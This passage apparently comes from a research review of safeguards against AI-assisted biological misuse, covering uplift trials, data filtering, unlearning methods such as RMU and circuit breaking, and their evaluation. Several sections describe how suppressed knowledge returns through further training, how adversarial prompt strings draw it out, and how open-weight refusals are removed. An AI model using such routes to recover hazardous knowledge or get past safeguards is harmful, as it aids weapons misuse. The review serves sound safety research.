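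The laboratory trial also measured success differently from a benchmark. A benchmark gives credit for each question separately, whereas the trial's main outcome required people to complete three difficult tasks in a row. A model could help with some of them and still barely change how many people finished all three.

In the laboratory trial, models helped most clearly with a manual task, and one of their worst failures was in analysis, so it would be too simple to conclude that models help with thinking and not with manual work. The assembly choice was more like the other trial's software task than like bench work, yet the outcomes differed. One possible reason is that participants in the software task could program, so they could run checks on a model's proposal, while laboratory novices had little way to tell a good choice from a bad one. Neither trial was set up to test this.

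### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Before the reanalysis, a popular explanation for the laboratory result was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing. If that lack is the main obstacle, models that produce text can't help a novice much, and high scores on written tests are a poor guide to danger.

The historical case for this view is strong. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet weapons facility that received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon. Its staff still needed five years, and the designers working beside them, to produce it. Instructions leave out what their authors do without thinking, and must be adapted to local equipment and conditions.

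On this account, teams hold some of the missing knowledge collectively, in shared ways of working that disappear when the members separate. Organisations can also help or hinder learning. A chatbot that coaches one person does not supply any of this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice can't judge whether a model's advice is right, and that making an agent is only the first of several stages, each needing different skills.

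Olvera makes a similar case about laboratory work in *Tacit Knowledge*. Biologists learn by apprenticeship and repeated failure, and a written instruction to handle something gently does not convey how gently. Olvera's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had about $1 billion and trained specialists but harmed nobody in one attempted biological attack. If execution is the hard part, tests of textbook knowledge measure the wrong thing. Olvera expects this barrier to weaken, though, as laboratory robots improve.

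In a reply published by RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security, because language models can put the elements of technical success into words. They judged the guidance accurate in their own conversations with three 2024 models. This is evidence that models can put more into words than sceptics assume. But Brent and McKelvey assessed the guidance as specialists, and the laboratory trial found that novices often fail when they try to act on good advice.

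SecureBio replies that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too wide a range of skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a protocol in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't need it.

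Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are attainable, citing the roughly 131,500 biological and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual biological engineering contest. Most of those people had teachers, so these figures are weak evidence that someone working alone and in secret could acquire the same skills.

The control group in Active Site's trial is better evidence, because nobody taught its members. Within eight weeks, more than half of them learned to keep cells growing, a task that researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. That supports SecureBio's view of basic skills. But only about 18% of the group succeeded at assembly and 12% at the remaining core task, and under 7% managed all three, so competence at one technique evidently isn't enough for a novice to complete a whole project.

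The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain anything or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, since a determined person could take more than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

The reanalysis weakens the claim that the low success rate shows a barrier of hands-on skill, since 31 people failed before hands-on skill could matter. But it also illustrates Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about novices, because 27 of them took the wrong components to the bench and evidently did not catch the mistake. That point depends on models making mistakes, however. As their advice improves, a novice's inability to check it matters less, and the dispute comes down to how much skill advice cannot replace.

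### Beam and the open-weight baseline

A trial with an internet-only control group measures how much AI helps people compared with the internet alone. A company about to release a model may only want to know whether it helps people more than the models they can already download. Reflection AI ran a small trial to test this before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices without a scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, without knowing which they had. They relied only on the assigned model, and no one did any laboratory work. A specialist graded the plans on 14 weighted items, with some credit for how far a plan got through the stages in order.

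The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, so Beam's uplift relative to Kimi K3 was −6.2 points. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1, and each group would have had only one non-zero plan.

Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, and concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift over the web. If people with a model score close to zero, the model can't have added much to their score on this test. But 17 of 20 people scored zero, so the test was too hard to reveal smaller improvements, and five hours is a short time for a beginner. The average also obscures the rare person who does well, who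 matters most for safety. One in ten Kimi users did well, and a sample of 20 can't show whether that was due to luck, prior knowledge or the model.

The result also doesn't show that Beam has less biological knowledge. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against 60% for Kimi K3, though it trailed by ten points on a test of rarer biological knowledge. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If refusals held the Beam group back, the group's low score reflects the model's behaviour more than its knowledge. The distinction matters for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can modify that behaviour.

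This baseline is reasonable for a release decision, because withholding a weaker model would not take away the help that people can already get from Kimi K3. But repeating the comparison for each new model can miss a gradual rise in novices' success rate. If five successive models each added two percentage points, each developer could describe its own contribution as immaterial, even though the total increase would be ten points. Only a fixed baseline, such as people with ordinary web access and no model, would show the total.

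## What can filtering the training data prevent?

Data filtering aims to remove dangerous information before a model can learn it. If it works, the model can't recall that information for anyone, including a user who tricks it into ignoring its safety training or a thief who steals the weights.

Deciding what to remove is the hard part of filtering. A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and text that might help an attacker overlaps with text that doctors, students and vaccine researchers need.

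### Word lists and classifiers

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from research papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept the 6,178 terms that appeared much more often in these papers than chance would explain. The filter then flagged every training document that contained two or more of these terms.

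Searching for words takes little compute but is imprecise. When the researchers tested the word list on labelled documents, including ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged were false alarms.

A second stage can return some of the harmless flagged documents to the training data. A classifier, a small model trained here on about 198,000 labelled examples, scores how likely each flagged document is to contain proxy knowledge. The researchers returned only documents that scored below about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the classifier found almost no sign of proxy knowledge. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

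Plenty of harmless text still failed the second stage. A small random sample of the rejected documents includes Wikipedia's page on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The researchers did not measure the error rate on the real training data, because they would have had to label a huge amount of text.

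Filtering also requires training a new model from scratch, since it can't remove what an existing model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

### What the filtered models lost

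The stronger of the two main filters used only the word list and removed every document it flagged. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weaker filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it added the classifier, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

The table gives results on the harder version of the WMDP biology test, which scores each answer option separately, and on tests of general ability. MMLU is a broad exam in 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of reading and common sense. Guessing would score 25% in the first two columns.

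| Filter | WMDP biology, harder format | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weaker | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Stronger | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The stronger filter reduced proxy knowledge scores to chance, and the weaker one reduced them to within two points of chance. The paper reports no observed loss of unrelated abilities, which is accurate for the weaker filter but slightly overstated for the stronger one, which lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weaker filter raised the average score, but filtering probably didn't make the model better, because nearly all of the gain comes from one reading test, LAMBADA, on which the paper gives the ordinary model 47.1% in one set of results and 51.9% in another.

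O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, and came to think that filters more often remove too little than too much. But their models were small, and they stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test. That model scored only 11 points above chance on the harder format, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 46.3% on that format. A more capable model might also learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

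The researchers also tried teaching a filtered model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with wrong facts and added the results to the training data. Adding the false papers worked no better than filtering alone, and on several tests it raised the model's score. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model more familiar with the language of biology, which helped it exploit cues in the questions.

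Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so removing them removes the fact. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact. If they are right, filtering can limit the information a model can give an attacker but can't make the model more likely to refuse.

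### How a three-point fall becomes a third

Anthropic published its own experiment the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% reduction in performance on hazardous questions. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% for the ordinary model to 30.8% for the filtered one.

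The two descriptions agree once one subtracts the 25% expected from guessing:

ordinary model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance

filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance

relative reduction: 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33%

The 33% reduction is calculated correctly, and subtracting chance is sensible, because otherwise a model that had lost all its knowledge would appear to have kept most of it. But the reduction is from a low starting point. By the guessing formula used earlier for WMDP, the ordinary model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8%. The small margin above chance also makes the percentage imprecise. Anthropic reports an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each score, and if that is a standard error, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 22% to 44%.

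Measured this way, O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter prevented about half of the knowledge on the ordinary WMDP format and all of it on the harder one. Anthropic used the ordinary format, so some of the 5.8 remaining points may come from cues in the answer options. If so, Anthropic's filter prevented more than a third of the knowledge. The two experiments also used different models and training data, so their results can't be used to rank the filters.

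Anthropic's experiment may be most useful for showing how hard it is to classify harmful documents. The team tried six methods, testing most on harmful and harmless documents written by an AI model, because no labelled ones were available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what counted as harmful, did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. But it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model trained for the job scored 0.94.

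As a compromise, Chen, Tucker and colleagues had the small model screen everything and Claude review what it flagged. When they trained a model on data filtered this way, its score on hazardous questions rose slightly. The small model worked better alone, and it produced the 33% result. The team suspects that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones for the classifier test to be a good guide to filtering performance. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a different approach, identifies getting good labels at scale as filtering's critical challenge.

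Anthropic could make the filter stricter by changing its threshold, but making it too strict mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold that produced the 33% figure, the team found no significant loss on any of its tests of harmless capabilities, though the mathematics results were noisy.

### Removing words instead of documents

If a long article about renovating a kitchen includes one paragraph on resetting a dishwasher, a filter that works on whole documents to block dishwasher advice must either discard the whole article or let that paragraph through. This matters because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French although its training text was almost entirely English, apparently from French phrases quoted in English documents.

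In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in two ways. The first kept the unwanted tokens as context but did not train the model to predict them. The second replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

The study used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Training models large enough to show dangerous capabilities was too expensive, but a fairly small model can learn some medicine. The filter was meant to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is similar enough that an imprecise filter would remove some of it too.

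To label the tokens, they used an existing model whose internal features other researchers had already separated out. They identified 600 features that respond to medical content and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that needed less.

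The comparison between the two approaches used models of 521 million parameters, trained with filters of varying strictness that removed between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical ability, the models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering. This is probably because, as in the kitchen example, a token filter can keep the harmless text around a medical passage.

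The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, a model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance on biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

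The figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts medical text, including its vocabulary and style as well as its facts, so it does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. When the models wrote free-form answers to ordinary health questions, the drop in correctness, as graded by an AI judge, was much smaller but still large. The paper reports it as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

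Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that filtering leaves a model too ignorant of a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models with placeholders refused them twice as often as the ordinary model, and were no more likely to refuse harmless requests. The models trained with document filtering struggled to distinguish medical questions from harmless requests. The researchers think the token-filtered models learned to separate material they had been trained on from material they hadn't.

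When the researchers deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Stricter filtering can compensate, but it removes more harmless text. The researchers found that this loss affected larger models less, because those models could learn the harmless subjects from what was left.

It isn't clear how well the results for medicine carry over to weapons. Medicine is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, but hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary virology, so it may be harder for a classifier to separate. *Bergson* (2026) estimated how much each token contributed to a model's performance on WMDP's biology questions. Removing tokens based on these estimates increased the model's prediction error on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal. This is evidence that the method can find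 influential tokens, but the experiment didn't show how many more questions the model would get wrong.

For models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, Boyi Wei, Siegel and Henderson found that relevant knowledge may persist after filtering (*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues judged filtering only moderately effective for protein language models (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

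### Is it worth the loss to science?

In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, gave a much less favourable account of filtering. Wei wrote that Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right approach. Removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved the results, but that success would probably have meant removing so much chemistry and biology that the models became much less useful to scientists.

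Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's replies. When someone finds a new way around the classifiers, the company can update them without training another model.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work behind *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but said that it left out the evidence needed to judge it. Wei had given no figures for how much hazardous knowledge the filters removed or how much knowledge of related science was lost with it. Wei also had not said whether Anthropic used a simple word list or a more careful method, whether the tests were exam questions or longer tasks for agents, or whether some of the conclusions were extrapolated from simpler experiments. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents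 with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's own project, replacing them with general biology had restored most of the harmless knowledge lost through filtering.

The published results conflict with Wei's account less than they seem to. Anthropic's experiment reduced the share of answers a model knew from about 12% to about 8%, which is arguably a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect with a broader filter, whose word list includes many ordinary immunology and laboratory terms. Both sets of results fit a pattern in which broader filters have larger effects.

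There is little public evidence on how much a broad filter reduces a model's usefulness for legitimate work. O'Brien points out that the filtered models kept their scores on MMLU's biology questions, but those are at high-school and college level. A model could keep those scores and still lose much of its value to a virologist who wants help with research. O'Brien's models were too weak to be of much use to a virologist even without filtering, so they can't show whether this happens. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and raises the possibility that some dangerous abilities are so entangled with general knowledge that no method could separate them cleanly, but it doesn't present measurements of this.

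Wei's point about tools has better support, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. One could further argue that if a filtered model can look up what it doesn't know, its developer needs some way to stop it from misusing what it finds, and that a developer who had that might not need filtering at all.

Rathi and Radford reply that a model without knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system much more text in which to spot a harmful project. Filtering could therefore make other safeguards more effective even if it didn't stop the model by itself. This requires someone to monitor the model's written reasoning, and that text has to reflect the model's actual reasoning closely enough for monitoring to work.

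The classifiers that Wei prefers run on a company's own servers, so people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can avoid them. They can also undo training that taught the model to refuse. O'Brien therefore thinks the debate about filtering out useful science mainly concerns companies like Anthropic, which have other protections and could keep a more knowledgeable version for approved scientists. Developers of open-weight models have few alternatives to filtering. *DETER* (2026) proposes one and uses filtering as its main baseline.

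Some developers filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it screened the training data of its open-weight model with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found that none explained how the filter worked, how much it removed or what difference it made. Wei's case against filtering is persuasive for a company that controls access to its models and monitors their use. It is much weaker for open-weight models, because without filtering they may have no lasting protection against recall.

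### Could a model work out what is missing?

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable model could reason its way back to whatever a filter removed, since people discovered that knowledge in the first place.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) studied this question with harmless facts. In one experiment, the researchers further trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although it had no examples to follow and did not write out any reasoning. It had inferred the answer by combining information from training documents, none of which contained the answer itself.

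*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a related ability with fictitious chatbots. Models learned descriptions of how each chatbot behaved, then were asked to identify which one had produced a set of sample replies. GPT-4o succeeded for some of the behaviours. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability, which suggests that it may grow as models improve.

Both experiments are evidence that a model can infer a fact left out of its training data. But the experiments made the inference considerably easier. The first model had already learned about Paris and its location, so it only had to connect the clues to that city, and a few distances are enough to identify a location. The clues were also all in one small training set, whereas in a filtered training set, any hints about a hazardous fact would be scattered among hundreds of millions of documents on other subjects.

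Some facts are also much easier to infer than others. A model that understands siphons may be able to work out why a dishwasher empties too early, but it can't work out what error code 14 means, because the manufacturer chose the number. Some facts in biology follow from general principles, but many were discovered through laboratory experiments that could have turned out differently. GPT-6 Astra did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for predicting unpublished experimental results, which suggests that even a very capable model can't yet replace much of that laboratory work, though this is little evidence about facts that are easier to infer.

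Filtering had a stronger effect on Rathi and Radford's larger models than on their smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were better at filling the gaps. Anthropic found a similar trend for removable knowledge modules, which matched the performance of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Those models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, however, and none of the experiments tested whether a filtered model could recover a missing fact by reasoning at length. Today's leading models might be able to reconstruct hazardous biology in this way. That is still a conjecture, but the results from small models are not enough to rule it out.

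Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter or from a handful of documents it finds with a search tool. In both cases, the model would get the missing information from outside and would not have to rediscover it. A better filter could address the first problem, and restrictions on search could address the second, but neither would stop a model that could work out the answer from harmless facts.

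## What does unlearning remove?

Unlike filtering, unlearning works on an existing model, and it costs far less than training a new one. Most of the published evidence supports only the claim that the model has stopped expressing the targeted knowledge, not the stronger claim, implied by the name, that the knowledge is gone.

### Erasing and suppressing

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Reliable removal means taking documents out of the training data and training a new model, but even that model may produce the information.

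Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that approximate this kind of retraining. If D is the full training set and F is the set of documents to forget, their condition is:

distance(unlearned model, model trained on D without F) ≤ a small tolerance

The distance can be between the models' weights or between their behaviour. Safety research usually targets a subject such as virology rather than a precise list of documents, so Yoon and colleagues describe WMDP as a test of suppression. Their definition of unlearning suits privacy better than weapons. If a patient asks a company to forget their medical records, the concern is whether those records still influence the model. With hazardous biology, a model could meet the definition perfectly and still have learned the same facts from documents outside F.

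The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by how deeply they change the model. The shallowest change what the model says, while others weaken its internal traces of the knowledge. True forgetting would make the model equivalent to one retrained without that knowledge. The survey treats true forgetting as the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, but found no method that achieves it. That standard makes sense against an attacker who has the weights, but reliable suppression might be enough against someone who can only send prompts to a company's server.

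### Why a low score fits both

Suppose two models each score 25% on a closed-book, four-option test about dishwasher error codes. One never saw a service manual, while the other read hundreds before its developer trained it to answer at random whenever an error code came up. Their scores match even though only the first model lacks the knowledge.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) created an extreme case of this. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

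A third model started from random weights and imitated the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic when the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division. Since the models' outputs matched before the extra training, the difference in learning speed must come from what the first model's weights still held. The experiment doesn't show how much that was. The model may have kept a large vocabulary or only some general ability to process Korean, but a closed-book test would have missed either.

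The third model also suggests a way to turn suppression into something closer to erasure. A developer can unlearn a subject and then train a fresh model to imitate the result, which copies the behaviour but not most of the hidden knowledge. Companies already use this kind of imitation, called distillation, to make cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried starting from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. For a leading model, though, even 60% of the original training cost would be very expensive.

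### Scrambling a subject

As a model reads, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text and that the next layer works from. The method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), spoils these numbers for chosen subjects. It gives the model further training that penalises two things:

penalty = distance from a random target on hazardous text + α × distance from the original activations on ordinary text

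The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one fixed, random direction and makes them very large, which makes them hard for later layers to use. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

RMU cut the WMDP biology score of Yi-34B, a model from 2023, from 75.3% to 30.7%. By the guessing formula, the model went from knowing about 67% of the answers to knowing about 8%. Its score on MMLU, the broad exam, fell by only two points. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish, and a smaller model's score on those fell about as much as its score on the public set. This supports their assumption that the public questions are a proxy for more hazardous knowledge.

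RMU was less precise on neighbouring subjects. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell sharply, although those questions cover introductory material. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that might remain hidden in the model. A simple classifier used to identify the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask information. But such a classifier can find only information that the activations encode in a simple form. RMU also changes just three layers, and they concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they tried to extract answers from an unlearned model, it produced gibberish. A model never trained on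 virology would probably write fluent sentences with mistakes, so the gibberish looks more like disrupted processing than missing knowledge.

Circuit breaking extends the same idea. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to interrupt a model partway through a harmful reply, whatever prompt had led to it. Their method drops the random target and compares the model's new activations on harmful text with its original ones:

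overlap = cosine of the angle between the new and original activations

An overlap of 1 means the two sets of activations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Training pushes the overlap down to zero, while a second penalty limits changes to the activations on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues applied this method at six layers of their models, with biology papers as the harmful text. Neither RMU nor circuit breaking includes a step that finds a fact in the weights and deletes it.

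### What a recall test misses

Activations also depend on the text in the prompt, so a virology abstract that a user pastes in can set off the scrambling. This is consistent with the trouble circuit-broken models had with supplied passages. RMU works similarly and may have the same effect, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test it.

Circuit breaking and filtering had similar closed-book results. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each option separately. A developer who saw only these results would have little reason to prefer either method, but a user with a folder of relevant papers could get much more help from the filtered model.

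A recall test also doesn't measure how long a safeguard will last. Filtering lasts longer than suppression because later training, even on unrelated text, can undo suppression. A closed-book score can therefore understate how well circuit breaking protects a hosted model with a search tool, and overstate how well it protects an open-weight model.

The two methods can also work together. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped keep its scores low when sample questions and answers came before the test question.

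### Acting during training

Two newer methods try to prevent or isolate the knowledge during training, so that there is less to suppress later. *Beyond Data Filtering*, published by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere in December 2025, gathers knowledge of a subject into a small set of parameters that the developer then deletes. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched those parameters off for some of the other text, so that the model learned to work without them, and trained the whole model normally on the rest. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

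This design is attractive because it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise in biology, biology text that the classifier missed tends to update them too. The researchers measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have trained on all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the usual way. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

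On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than a strict filter that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, yet it kept more knowledge of those other subjects. The removal was about as hard to reverse as with strict filtering, and regaining the lost biology took seven times as much further training as after RMU. The method needs about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

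These models are very small, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text but didn't test whether they could answer biology questions. The researchers also expect the method to share filtering's main weakness, since a model that has lost its biology parameters could probably still use a biology paper in its prompt.

*DETER*, from November 2026, adds suppression to filtering. The researchers used medicine as the proxy subject and first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one training step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much further training on medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.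 A larger rise in error on medical questions means the model knew less medicine before the further training.

| Method | Rise in error on medical questions | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
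| *DETER* | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

Before the further training, RMU appeared to have removed the most medical knowledge. But the RMU model caught up after about a fourteenth of the training the *DETER* model needed. A developer who chose between the two by their initial scores would have picked the one whose unlearning was far less durable.

The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind at each size. General performance hardly changed. The model lost some biology knowledge, more than with document filtering alone but less than with RMU.

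The 2.09 million tokens are about twenty times the starting figure of 0.10 million in *DETER*, but only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training. Whichever method was used, the model eventually reached the unfiltered model's level. The starting figure also varies widely between studies. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up, several hundred times as many as in *DETER*. The two studies used different subjects, models and training methods, so the ratios within each study are more informative than the token counts.

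### When the test teaches the answer

Many evaluations of unlearning share WMDP's weaknesses. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compares twelve methods and concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it does not measure the model's open-ended answers. Stronger tests try to elicit knowledge that may remain in the model after unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests can understate success by supplying the knowledge they are supposed to detect.

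One such test puts a string of text, chosen by software, in front of every question. In a study that Feng and colleagues examined, the string was 100 tokens long and each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000. They compared how much information it could carry with how much one would need to record the right options for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions, about the score that the test had drawn out:

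capacity of the string: 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

answers to 55% of the questions: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The string could therefore, in principle, have held the answers. The calculation doesn't show that it did, and the software chose it using fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues then showed that a string can raise scores even when there is no unlearning to reverse. They made one using a model that had memorised the test, and it raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Part of that gain may have come from better guessing, since many WMDP questions have telltale options.

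The answer format also strongly affects the score. With one of these strings, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when it had to pick a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Depending on the format, the same model appears to have kept most of the knowledge or almost none of it.

Tests that use further training can also mislead because an unlearned model may improve by learning patterns in how the questions are written, rather than by recovering what it once knew. Feng and colleagues trained a model on questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, and its accuracy improved on questions about the others. Facts about one made-up person shouldn't reveal anything about another, so the model must have picked up such patterns.

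These criticisms weaken some of the evidence that unlearning fails and some of the evidence that it works. They apply less to the Korean experiment, because Lee, Foote and colleagues gave the same further training to a model that had never known Korean. Anything the training taught should have helped both models. The English-only model was a control, like the internet-only group in a trial with people.

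Yoon and colleagues want every claim of unlearning to include a comparison with a reference model trained without the data in question. They accept that nobody will retrain a leading model just to provide one, and suggest using smaller retrained models or an earlier version of the same model instead. For hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues have already released their filtered and unfiltered models, which researchers could use as a small-scale reference pair.

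A reference model is most useful if the test covers more than the original questions. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trained a model on another developer's worked mathematics solutions without permission and now has to remove their influence. The model may fail on those problems and still be better at mathematics for having trained on the solutions, so they recommend testing the wider skill on new problems. For a dangerous capability, that would mean checking whether the model can still do the harmful task, since it might fail every question about the removed facts but keep much of the skill it gained from them.

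Feng and colleagues ask evaluators to state how much information a test could have put into the model, and to report results in several answer formats. They also recommend testing whether the model can still reproduce specific training text. If it can, the unlearning has failed, but the model may retain the content in another form even when it can't reproduce the text.

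## What can controlling access achieve?

Access control limits who can use a model's knowledge without removing it, unlike filtering and unlearning, which change what the model can recall. Access control can also apply to documents and tools. The table matches each source of help to the safeguards that could reduce it.

| Source of help | Safeguard | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Data filtering | Experiments, on fairly small models |
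| Recall | Unlearning | Experiments, though further training often restores the knowledge |
| Reasoning over provided material | Limits on sensitive data | Argument |
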